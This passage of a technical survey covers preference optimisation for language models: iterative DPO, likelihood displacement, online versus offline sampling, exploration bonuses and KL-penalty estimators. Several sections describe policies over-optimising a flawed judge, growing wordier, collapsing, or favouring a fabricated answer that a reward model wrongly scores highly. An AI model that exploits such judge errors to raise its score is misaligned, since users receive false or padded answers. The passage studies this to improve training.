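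The evidence for accumulation is only suggestive. With 1,000 test prompts, sampling error alone is about 1.5 points on each win rate, so the drop from 61.5% to 59.7% could be chance. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4.1-nano fell more clearly, from 28.7% to 23.4%. Using a blend of earlier policies as the reference model raised the round-three result by 8.7 points with 10% label noise, but also by 6.9 points with no noise, so label errors can't be the whole problem.

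Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) show more cleanly that the starting point matters in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave a model a quirk, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, and ran repeated DPO in which the latest model's answers were always preferred to the initial model's. This is an extreme case of labels that err in the same direction every time. The quirk reliably grew when each round continued from the previous model, in some runs until it could grow no further, but mostly did not grow when each round restarted from the initial model and inherited only the data. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and the growth stopped after the second round.

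This kind of growth is easy to miss. In one run with the mystical trait, an AI judge rated the answers only slightly less coherent, but the average sentence had become very short by the fourth round. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes something similar in a model trained to put another model's internal states into words. Over up to six rounds of DPO, the gains shrank and each output became more repetitive, so the researchers picked the checkpoint with the best validation score instead of the last one.

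*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, repeated self-rewarding rounds are stable and can recover from a poor initial model. The proof assumes that the best response stays ahead of its closest competitor by a fixed margin, at every prompt and in every round. This assumption may well hold when errors are small and scattered, but it excludes the case in which training itself pushes a worse response into the lead.

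### Both responses can become less likely

DPO is meant to make the preferred response more likely, but its loss depends only on the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses. Suppose both start with a log-probability of −10, and training moves the preferred response to −12 and the rejected one to −20. The gap grows from 0 to 8 nats, so at β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37, even though the preferred response is now about seven times less likely.

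DPO can make the chosen response less likely, an effect that Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The effect is common. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected test responses fell sharply after DPO. When both fall, other responses must become more likely, and the loss does not determine which ones.

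To find out where the probability goes, Razin and colleagues trained each model on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained the billion-parameter model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability.

This happens because a language model scores each token by multiplying its internal state by that token's vector, and an update on a preference pair pushes the state in the direction of the winner's vector minus the loser's. Suppose, for simplicity, that the vectors differ only in one coordinate, which records how affirmative a word is: +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is +1, so the update pushes the state towards affirmation. This lowers the scores of both "No" and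 "Never" and raises the score of "Yes".

Longer responses behave in much the same way when the model represents the preferred and rejected responses similarly. Razin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer refusing unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar representations prevented this drop more effectively than adding a weighted negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, −log π(y_w|x) multiplied by a weight, to the loss. This term rewards high probability for the preferred response.

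A falling likelihood isn't always a bad sign, however. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO and two related losses. Models that gave the preferred responses the highest probability did not win most often, and a somewhat lower probability went with more varied answers that generalised better. To detect when the decline has gone too far, they recommend watching the ten most probable next tokens. Entropy over these ten normally rises as the preferred token becomes less dominant. If entropy starts to fall, other tokens have become dominant. If the ten tokens' combined probability shrinks, the output is becoming random, and the model may start switching between languages.

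Training on fresh samples should help prevent displacement, because any response that gains probability is more likely to appear in the next batch, where the judge can reject it. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), offline DPO with a low β often lost the required output format, while online GRPO never did. Lanchantin and colleagues found that the probability of chosen answers did not fall much in online DPO, and that adding an NLL term did not help. But in the search runs by Deng and colleagues, which were also online, the probability of correct answers still fell.

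One reason is that, by step 140, about 60% of the wrong answers in those runs opened with a search that found the same documents as the search in a correct answer. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same score, so it penalised these good searches along with the mistakes that followed.

### Large updates make later gradients noisier

PPO and GRPO can make several updates on one batch of responses, but after the first update, the policy differs from the one that generated the batch. The algorithms correct for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the policy that generated the batch. This correction adds noise. For example, if a response's probability has risen from 1% to 10% since the batch was generated, the response appears in the batch about once in a hundred samples, and each appearance counts ten times. An estimate of how often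 the current policy gives this response then has about eleven times the variance of an estimate from the same number of fresh samples. The weights vary more the further an update moves the policy, which is why PPO clips them.

Low probabilities also enlarge the gradients directly. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This is 0.01 when p is 99% and 0.5 when p is 50%. A policy that has come to assign lower probabilities to the tokens it samples therefore takes bigger steps in response to the same rewards.

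Deng and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which correct answers become less likely, the gradients from wrong answers grow, and these gradients make correct answers less likely still. To check this, they applied single updates at different stages of training. By steps 120 to 140, one update made the correct answers less likely on more than half of the questions. They then added a penalty that applies only when an update lowers the probability of a search or an answer that training should preserve. Without the penalty, one model collapsed around step 200. A weak penalty delayed the collapse to about step 220, and one twenty times stronger prevented it for at least 500 steps. This is good evidence that the falling likelihood causes the collapse.

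Old samples can also destabilise DPO, even though it doesn't use these probability ratios as weights. Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often they refreshed the model that writes the responses. In maths, refreshing it every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update. On chatbot requests, refreshing it every 100 updates was too unstable to use, but every 5 or 10 updates worked well. The two tasks had different training settings, so the safe interval may depend on those as much as on the task.

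### Length grows from round to round

If a judge favours long answers, the first round of training makes the policy wordier. The next round's pairs then contain longer answers, and the judge again tends to pick the longer one in each pair. This is over-optimisation, since the problem comes from the judge's bias, but repeated rounds make it much worse.

Iterative length-regularised DPO (iLR-DPO), from 2024, was an early correction for wordiness. Its developers found that plain iterative DPO improved a model's answers but could also lengthen them. With a length penalty, their 7-billion-parameter model reached a length-controlled win rate of 50.5% against a version of GPT-4 without becoming wordier.

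The penalty subtracts γ|y| from the reward, where |y| is the length of the response and γ is a small positive number. Carried through the derivation of DPO, this adds one term to the loss, in which m is again the difference between the two implicit rewards:

L = −E[ log σ( m + γ(|y_w| − |y_l|) ) ]

If the winner is longer, the extra term is positive, so length already accounts for part of the preference in the loss. With γ = 0.002 and a winner 500 tokens longer than the loser, the term equals 1, and the pair's gradient weight at the start of a round is 0.27 instead of the usual 0.5. If the winner is 500 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73.

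In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) divided a fixed number of preference pairs between rounds and found that more rounds with fewer pairs each gave steadier training and a higher peak. Going below 20,000 pairs per round added little. But the extra rounds made the answers much longer.

Shen and colleagues suspected that the two answers in each pair were too alike. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, chosen and rejected answers averaged 0.86 when the model wrote both, compared with 0.64 for answers from a mixture of other models. A reward model has trouble ranking such similar answers correctly. They also suggest that similar pairs produce excessively large gradients, but this is hard to reconcile with the proof by Wang and colleagues that gradients shrink as answers become more alike. Unreliable ranking is the more convincing explanation, because a reward model that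 can't distinguish answers by quality may rank them by length instead.

Their method, agreement-aware iterative preference optimisation (AIPO), changes the loss. Let s be the policy's log-probability for the winner minus its log-probability for the loser, and s_ref the same quantity for the reference model. The DPO loss is −log σ(β(s − s_ref)). AIPO replaces it with

−log σ( β(s − (1 + α) s_ref) )

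where α is positive, and adds an NLL term. At the start of a round s equals s_ref, so a pair's weight in the gradient is σ(αβ s_ref). The weight is above one half when the reference model already finds the winner more likely, and below one half when it disagrees with the judge. Long answers tend to have lower probabilities, so the loss usually gives less weight to pairs with a longer winner, much as iLR-DPO does. The match is loose, though, with a correlation of −0.47 between s_ref and the difference in length.

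In tests over several rounds, the new loss gave competitive results with much shorter answers. On its own, the loss lowered the probabilities of both responses, but the NLL term largely stopped this. Adding the same term to ordinary DPO made little difference. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with AIPO had a length-controlled win rate of 46.2% with answers of 1,977 characters, compared with 38.8% and 2,066 characters for a rival iterative method. Shen and colleagues chose which round to report by its score on Arena-Hard, another of their benchmarks, so their Arena-Hard results are probably somewhat inflated.

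Later work has treated length penalties with more caution. Lanchantin and colleagues left the loss unchanged and chose the checkpoint with the highest length-adjusted reward. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) warns that penalising length in GRPO often causes a sudden, severe drop in length and accuracy. This may happen because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If every answer to a hard problem is wrong, the rewards differ only by the length penalty. Dividing by their tiny standard deviation makes those differences as large as the usual gap between right and wrong answers, so the policy learns to stop early on problems it can't solve.

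## What fresh samples do without any penalty

Sampling from the current policy and penalising its distance from the reference model are separate remedies, but many studies introduce them together, which makes it hard to tell which one helped. To isolate the effect of fresh samples, an experiment has to either keep the penalty the same and change only where the responses come from, or drop the penalty. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that keep the penalty, and it suggests that fresh samples help considerably, provided the judge can assess them.

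### Coverage

In the earlier example by Rafailov and colleagues, responses A and B are labelled, and the DPO loss does not determine the probability of a third, unlabelled response, C. Updates on A and B also change parameters that affect C, so C can gain probability by accident. If C is a fluent answer containing a false claim, there is no label to lower its probability again.

This is a failure of coverage, which means how well the training data represent the responses the policy may come to produce. A simple measure is the largest value of π*(y|x)/μ(y|x), where π* is the policy training aims for and μ is the distribution that supplied the responses. If π* gives a response a probability of 0.5 and μ gives it 0.001, the ratio is 500. A high ratio means poor coverage, because some responses that π* would produce rarely appear in the data.

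When the policy generates its own pairs, the judge can reject C. If the policy produces C with a probability of 10%, then 18% of pairs compare C with another response, or about 23 in a batch of 128. If that probability has already reached 98%, only 4% of pairs do, because nearly all the others contain C twice. Errors are therefore easier to correct early, which is a reason to refresh the samples often.

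All this depends on the judge. If it wrongly prefers C, the same pairs make C even more likely. A reward model that developers never retrain will repeat the mistake in every round, and its accuracy can also fall. In Tang and colleagues' online runs, the preference model agreed with the gold model less often as the policy moved away from the responses in the original comparisons. They think this partly explains over-optimisation in online training.

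Guo and colleagues showed how closely a policy can follow its judge. When they told the AI judge to favour answers that were "helpful and very short", the average answer shrank from about 120 tokens to about 40. Human raters' quality scores fell from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5, barely above the supervised model's 3.19. A policy would presumably learn an accidental bias just as readily as this deliberate one.

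### Why online training wins with the same comparisons

The online advantage that Tang and colleagues found is puzzling because the preference model used in online training learned only from the comparisons that the offline policy also used, so it could add no information about the gold model's preferences. Both policies had 770 million parameters and used the IPO loss with the same reference model. Tuning favoured the offline method, whose settings were chosen from three learning rates, three penalty strengths and two training lengths, while the online method used a single setting.

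Tang and colleagues tested several explanations, beginning with coverage. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on the result. Training on the pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run exactly. Training on the shuffled pairs gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on a dataset from Chatbot Arena, even though the responses and labels were the same. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. The policy seems to need to train on each response at about the time it would write that response itself.

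Better responses did not close the gap either. When both responses in each pair came from the final online policy, offline training improved only slightly on the supervised model. Data in which at least one response came from the supervised model worked better, probably because offline training starts from that model.

The policies' ability to tell good responses from bad did not explain the gap either. The offline policies, used as classifiers, ranked 60% to 70% of the original pairs correctly. The online policies did no better than chance on these pairs but wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, accuracy had little relation to the win rate.

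Larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap slowly but did not close it. The shuffled online data became much more useful at these sizes and came close to matching online training on two of three tasks. Coverage may therefore explain more of the online advantage in today's models, which are far larger.

The test closest to training without any penalty used a loss that only raises the probability of the winner in each pair and contains no reference model. Online training still did better than offline training on two of three tasks, with little difference on the Chatbot Arena data, so fresh samples can help even when nothing keeps the policy near its starting point. With this loss, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training, so the order of the data seems to matter mainly for losses that also lower the loser's probability. One possible reason is that lowering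 the probability of a response the policy rarely writes has little direct effect, but changes the probabilities of other responses in ways that no label controls.

### Fresh samples, fresh labels and better judges

Guo and colleagues also used the same β, 0.1, for online and offline DPO. The offline model's win rate against the supervised model dropped sharply at around step 3,500, while the online model's kept rising and overtook it after step 4,000. Human raters also preferred the online versions of two other methods, IPO (65% to 4%) and SLiC (71% to 2%), with the remaining comparisons tied. Like the DPO result, though, these figures also reflect the difference between AI and human labels.

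Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* by labelling all the pairs with one reward model. They trained a small model to summarise Reddit posts, either for five rounds on new samples or for five passes over the first round's samples. Over five repetitions, online DPO improved quickly, while offline DPO levelled off early and got worse after the first pass.

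Kim and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for general chat, with β at 0.05. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three online rounds, compared with 41.3% after three offline passes. Part of the four-point gap may come from more feedback rather than fresher samples, because the online model received new labels in every round while the offline model reused old ones.

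Some of the benefit may come from using a separate preference model rather than from sampling. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, compared offline with iterative DPO on models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, starting from the same comparisons. Iterative DPO won more often, but it also used a separate preference model, which judged newly generated responses more accurately than the implicit reward of a DPO policy, even though both started from the same supervised model.

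Zhang and colleagues then applied the separate preference model to the original pairs, without generating new responses. For each pair, the model estimated the probability that one response was better, such as 80%, and the policy trained on a blend of these probabilities and the original labels. Training took about 42% less time than iterative DPO and gave comparable results. This kind of distillation can add outside knowledge if the preference model is built on a different language model, so the result doesn't show that fresh samples are unnecessary. It does suggest that some of the gains that studies of iterative training attribute to fresh samples come from better preference judgements.

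This is compatible with Tang and colleagues' finding that accuracy did not predict performance, because they were measuring the policy's own accuracy, not that of the judge that labelled its training data. They also found that preference models were more accurate than policies of the same size.

### How one round improves the next

Kim and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect online training to need less data. The first batch of comparisons moves the policy closer to the target. The updated policy generates more of the responses that distinguish the target from the alternatives, so a second batch of the same size is more informative, and the process repeats with each later batch. Offline training draws every batch from the starting model, so its batches do not become more informative in this way.

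Let C measure how badly the starting model covers the target, R the greatest distance between their parameters, and ε the error that the developer will accept. Leaving out constants and minor factors, offline training needs at least C/ε² comparisons in the worst case. Online DPO needs about

max{ R²/ε², C log(R/ε) }

With C = 1,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, the number of comparisons is 100,000 for offline training and 10,000 for online training. Poor coverage multiplies the total number of comparisons offline, but online it mostly affects the early rounds.

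The theorem assumes a simple class of policies that includes the target, exact minimisation of the loss in each round, and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the true reward. If the judge is wrong, the policy converges to the judge's preferences instead. The target policy maximises the regularised objective with a fixed reference model, so the theorem is about adding fresh samples to a penalty, not replacing the penalty with them. The theorem also can't explain the shuffling experiment, because the order of the data doesn't affect the exact minimum of a loss, so part of the online advantage must come from how real networks train.

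### What the KL term adds to online learning

Theorists use two measures of learning efficiency, both defined in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026). Sample complexity is the number of samples needed to bring the error below a chosen threshold with high probability. Regret is the total shortfall, over all rounds, of the policies used relative to the best policy. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

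A KL penalty can make regret grow much more slowly because it curves the objective around its maximum. Suppose the reference model gives each of two responses 50% of the time, and the true reward of the first is higher by 0.1. An estimation error puts the second ahead by 0.1. Without a penalty, the policy always gives the second response and loses the full 0.1. With β = 1, the best policy gives the first response 52.5% of the time, and the policy based on the faulty estimate gives it 47.5% of the time. That policy scores only 0.005 below the best one on the regularised objective.

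If the true gap and the estimated gap are both half as large, the loss without a penalty is also half as large, at 0.05. The regularised loss falls to a quarter, 0.00125. In general the shortfall is exactly β KL(π̂‖π*), where π̂ is the policy based on the estimated rewards and π* the best regularised policy. For small errors, this is approximately

Var(estimated reward − true reward) / (2β)

with the variance taken over the best policy's responses. Estimation errors typically shrink in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds. Without a penalty, the loss in round t can therefore be proportional to 1/√t, and these losses add up to something proportional to √T. With the penalty, the loss is proportional to 1/t, and the total grows only like log T.

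Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound of this kind. Up to a constant, the regret is at most

(1/β) × d × log(N T)

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and d measures how often new data can surprise the learner. Reaching an error of ε takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε. An earlier algorithm for the same objective, which Xiong and colleagues published in 2023, had a guarantee proportional to 1/ε².

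The proof assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the feedback is the true reward plus random noise. It also requires an algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty to its reward estimates, but it does not assume that the reference model covers good responses. Zhao and colleagues analyse numerical rewards rather than comparisons, though they expect known techniques to extend the result to comparisons.

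The factor 1/β is one of two features that limit the bound's practical value. Over 10,000 rounds, √T is 100 and log T is about 9. Ignoring other factors, dividing log T by β gives 92 at β = 0.1 and 921 at β = 0.01. The logarithmic bound therefore has little or no advantage over √T at the weak penalties developers often use, unless training is very long.

Also, the regret counts only losses on the regularised objective. In the example with two responses, even the best regularised policy gives the worse response 47.5% of the time and so loses almost half of the 0.1 difference in true reward. The regret excludes this loss, so a policy can have very low regret and still give answers well below the best available.

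### When sampling from the policy is not enough

Fresh samples correct responses that the policy already writes. They do little to uncover a good response that it almost never writes. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can defeat online DPO even when there are only two responses and the judge is reliable. If the reference model gives the better response a tiny probability, then with substantial probability every policy stays at least 1/8 below the best value of the regularised objective for

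½ exp(1/(8β))

rounds, each with one new pair. At β = 0.01, this is about 134,000 rounds. At β = 0.05 it is only six, so the theorem is a serious warning only for very weak penalties. It doesn't conflict with the result by Kim and colleagues, whose first batch has to be about as large as C, and C can itself be exponentially large.

Xie and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards exploration. In each round, their algorithm (XPO) samples one response from the current policy and another, ỹ, from the reference model. It then minimises the DPO loss, summed over all the pairs so far, plus

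α Σ log π(ỹ|x)

where α is a small positive number. Lowering this term means making the reference model's typical responses less likely, which moves probability to others. The effect is clear in the example with A, B and C. The DPO loss is the same for a policy that gives A and B about 50% each as for one that gives them 1% each and C 98%. If ỹ is A, log π(ỹ|x) is about −0.7 for the first policy and −4.6 for the second, so XPO favours the second.

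That preference would be a serious problem in offline training, because nothing in the data supports C. In online training, the policy will generate C in the next round and the judge will label it. If C is good, the policy has found a useful new response, and if not, the new label makes C less likely. Theorists call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means treating untested options as good until there is evidence that they aren't.

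XPO's guarantee requires a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², as in the older results, but avoids the exponential dependence on 1/β. Developers can then reduce β as training gets longer and obtain a guarantee about the true reward, which the logarithmic bound doesn't provide at small β. However, the guarantee assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the XPO loss, which Xie and colleagues expect to become harder as β shrinks. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched other iterative methods with much less preference data.

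Value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO), which Cen and colleagues proposed at about the same time, uses a similar term both online and offline, but with opposite signs. Online, the term favours reward estimates under which a policy could achieve a high value. Offline, it favours estimates under which the achievable value is low, so the policy avoids responses that the data don't cover. According to Xie and colleagues, VPO's online guarantee applies only to rewards that are linear in known features, and still depends exponentially on the penalty strength.

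New samples justify optimism rather than caution only if they will receive reliable labels. A frozen reward model can score C as soon as the policy writes it, but the score may be wrong. An exploration bonus would then steer the policy towards the responses that the reward model scores least reliably, making over-optimisation likely.

The problem remains when comparisons don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) allow preferences to be cyclic, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They prove that a standard iterative method for this setting can also need exponentially many samples in 1/β, even though it samples from its latest policy in every round. They address this by also sampling from a second policy, chosen to expose the comparisons that the first has learned least about.

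Count-based exploration rewards novelty more directly. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, add a bonus to the DPO objective that averages

1/√(N(x, y) + λ)

over the policy's responses, where N(x, y) is the number of times the response has appeared in the data and λ is a constant. With λ = 1, the value is 1 for a new response, 0.5 for one seen three times and 0.1 for one seen 99 times. In the version of the method that they analyse, regret grows no faster than about √T if the reward is linear in known features.

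Counting exact repeats of a response is useless for language models, since almost every long response is unique. Bai and colleagues instead train a small network to predict random coin flips, +1 or −1, drawing a new one each time a response appears. The best prediction for a response seen n times is the average of its n flips, and the square of that average has an expected value of 1/n. Similar responses get similar predictions, so a reworded answer can be treated as familiar.

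## How a penalty keeps the model near its reference

Fresh samples help correct only the mistakes that the judge detects, whereas a KL penalty applies regardless of a response's score. The regularised objective has an exact solution, so we can calculate how much protection the penalty gives.

### The best policy is a reweighted reference

For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ]

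with the sum over all possible responses y. To find the policy that maximises it, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

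The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is smallest when π equals π*, so the best policy is π*.

Lambert, in the 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, calls π* the "reward-tilted reference". It keeps the reference model's probabilities but multiplies each one by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. For any two responses,

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

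A response that is a hundred times rarer than another under the reference model therefore becomes equally likely under the optimal policy once its proxy reward is higher by β log 100, or about 4.6β. The penalty discourages unusual responses, but a large enough scoring error will outweigh it. The penalty completely rules out only responses with a reference probability of zero, and language models give almost every sequence of tokens some probability.

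Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because the sum covers every possible text. Training has to approach π* by sampling instead.

### Three answers to one prompt

Suppose a model can give only three answers to a question about Paris. The plain answer is adequate, the detailed answer is better, and the fabricated answer recommends museums that don't exist. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. Their gold rewards are 0, 1 and −1, but the reward model is badly wrong about the fabricated answer, so the proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 5. The formula for π* then gives these policies:

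| β | Plain | Detailed | Fabricated | Expected proxy reward | Expected gold reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.600 | 0.390 | 0.010 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.528 | 0.441 | 0.031 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.440 | 0.471 | 0.089 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.337 | 0.472 | 2.70 | −0.13 | 1.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.984 | 4.94 | −0.97 | 4.46 |

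At β = 4, most of the probability that leaves the plain answer goes to the detailed one, and the gold reward rises slightly. By β = 2, the fabricated answer has become nine times as likely, which cancels the gain. At β = 1, the fabricated answer is the most common.

As β falls, an answer gains probability while its proxy reward is above the policy's average. The detailed answer has a proxy reward of 1, so it gains probability until the average reaches 1, at a β of about 1.85. Below that value, it loses probability to the fabricated answer, even though its own proxy reward is correct.

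The gold reward peaks at 0.411, near β = 3.4. The best possible policy would always give the detailed answer and score 1, but no value of β comes close, because the penalty cannot correct the reward model. It discourages the fabricated answer only because that answer is rare.

The penalty would work far better if the fabricated answer were much rarer under the reference model. Suppose its reference probability is one in a million, and the plain answer's probability is higher by the difference. At β = 0.5, the fabricated answer then has a probability of only 0.6%, and the gold reward is 0.81. But at β = 0.25, its probability is 96%. The penalty therefore works well when the reference model almost never makes the mistake that the judge rewards. Even then, it fails abruptly if β is too low.

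A good value of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, since only the ratio r/β appears in the solution. Ziegler and colleagues avoided choosing β directly by setting a target KL divergence and adjusting β during training. Lambert gives their rule:

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e)

where e is the relative error (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the policy is at 12 nats and the target is 10, e is 0.2 and β rises by 2%. This makes runs easier to compare, because they end at about the same distance from the reference model. Developers now mostly use a small fixed β or, in many recipes for reasoning models, no KL penalty at all.

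### The reward hidden in the policy

The solution also works backwards. Given the best policy and the reference model, the formula recovers the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward that DPO uses. At β = 1 in the example, the three log ratios are −1.15, −0.15 and 3.85, which are the proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 5 minus log Z (1.15). The detailed answer has a negative implicit reward although its proxy reward is positive, so only differences between implicit rewards for the same prompt are meaningful.

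The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. The term β log Z(x), the only one that could not be computed, is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels. Putting the remaining log ratios into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss. Rafailov and colleagues prove that restricting rewards to these log ratios loses no generality in principle. Under mild assumptions, any reward function matches some policy's implicit reward up to a constant for each prompt, and that constant affects neither the preferences nor the best policy.

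### Computing the penalty token by token

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log ratio is the sum of the tokens' log ratios. Lambert's *Regularization* gives code for the calculation. In it, the policy generates a response, both models score the text, and the program subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's for each generated token.

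Suppose a response has three tokens. The policy gave them probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3, and the reference model gives them 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5. The log ratios are 1.10, 0 and −0.51, which add up to 0.59. At β = 0.1, the first token receives a penalty of 0.11, the second none, and the third a bonus of 0.05.

The reward model usually gives only one score, at the end of the response. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers normally add this score at the last token but apply the KL penalty at every token. If the response scores 1.5, the three tokens in the example therefore receive rewards of −0.11, 0 and 1.55.

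A token can also affect the penalty on later tokens. An opening such as "As a pirate" might add little to the penalty itself but lead to many words that the reference model would rarely write. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that a loss computed separately for each token leaves out this effect, so it gives at best part of the gradient of the KL divergence between whole responses. The full gradient multiplies the gradient of each token's log probability by the sum of the log ratios from that token to the end. Earlier log ratios can be dropped to reduce noise, because the token cannot affect them.

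### A good estimate can have a bad gradient

Developers have to estimate the KL divergence from samples. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a widely used blog post, describes three estimators. With u = π_ref(y)/π(y) for a response or token y that the policy has sampled, they are

k1 = −log u

k2 = ½ (log u)²

k3 = u − 1 − log u

The estimator k1 of the KL divergence is the log of the policy's probability divided by the reference's. It is correct on average but noisy, because it is often negative although the true divergence never is. Half the square of this log ratio gives k2, which is never negative and is less noisy, but is biased. The third estimator, k3, adds u − 1 to k1, where u is the reference's probability divided by the policy's. Over the policy's own samples, u averages 1, so the addition reduces the noise without changing the average. Because log u is never greater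 than u − 1, k3 is also never negative.

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. The table gives bias and standard deviation as multiples of the true KL. The last column shows the result of applying each estimator to the three answers at β = 1, where the true KL is 1.55.

| Estimator | Bias at KL 0.005 | Standard deviation at KL 0.005 | Bias at KL 0.5 | Standard deviation at KL 0.5 | Average for the three answers |
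|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 | 1.55 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 | 3.64 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.55 |

For a penalty in the loss, k2 works better than k3, because training uses only the penalty's gradient and k3's gradient is worse. GRPO adopted k3, which seems the natural choice when judged by its value.

A change in the policy's parameters affects the KL divergence in two ways. It changes the log ratio of each response, and it changes how often the policy gives each response. When a program differentiates an estimate from a fixed batch of samples, it captures only the first effect. The correct gradient is

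∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) × ∇log π(y) ]

Developers can add the penalty to the objective in two places. If they put it in the reward, the program treats the estimate as a fixed number and subtracts β times that number from the response's score. If they put it in the loss, the program differentiates the estimate itself. Either way, the result is a coefficient multiplied by ∇log π(y). Treating each response as a single unit, the options are:

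| Estimator and place | Coefficient | What the average gradient reduces |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | −log u | Reverse KL |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | Nothing |
| k2 in the loss | −log u | Reverse KL |
| k3 in the loss | 1 − u | Forward KL |
| k3 in the reward | u − 1 − log u | Reverse KL minus forward KL |

With k1 in the loss, the reference model disappears from the gradient, because its probabilities don't depend on the policy's parameters. The remaining term averages to zero, so it only adds noise. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this on a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, whose training curves were almost the same with this penalty as with no penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) found that the noise can also make training unstable. In its maths experiments, this happened at some values of β with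 a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and at most values with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

With k3 in the loss, the policy does stay near the reference model, but training has a different target. Tang and Munos show that the best policy becomes

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. At β = 2, this gives the fabricated answer a probability of 57%, compared with 9% under the intended objective, and the expected gold reward is −0.38 instead of 0.38. A developer who believes the penalty is the reverse KL could therefore get much less protection from a given β than the theory promises.

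Liu and colleagues identify another problem with k3. If the policy greatly overuses a response, u is close to zero and the coefficient can't exceed 1, whereas the correct coefficient keeps growing. If the policy has almost dropped a response, u is very large. In the example at β = 0.5, the policy gives the plain answer only 0.27% of the time, and the coefficient for that answer is −223, compared with −5.4 for the correct gradient. Most batches would contain few such samples or none, but an occasional batch would produce a huge update.

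Putting k3 in the reward is worse still. k3 is positive whether the policy gives a response more often than the reference model does or less often. This is harmless when k3 is a loss, because its gradient moves the policy back towards the reference in both cases, but in the reward it penalises the policy for giving an answer it already gives too rarely. For the plain answer at β = 0.5, k3 is about 217, so each appearance would push its probability down further. Shah and colleagues tried this with β from 0.05 to 1, and both models partly or completely collapsed at every setting.

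### How much the choice matters in training

The errors matter less when the policy stays close to its reference, because forward and reverse KL are then nearly equal. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths with β = 0.001, and using k3 in the loss gave about the same reward at a given KL as using the correct gradient. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate one with 70 billion parameters, so that the two distributions started far apart. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while using k3 in the loss reduced it little. Accounting for each token's effect on later tokens sped up learning further.

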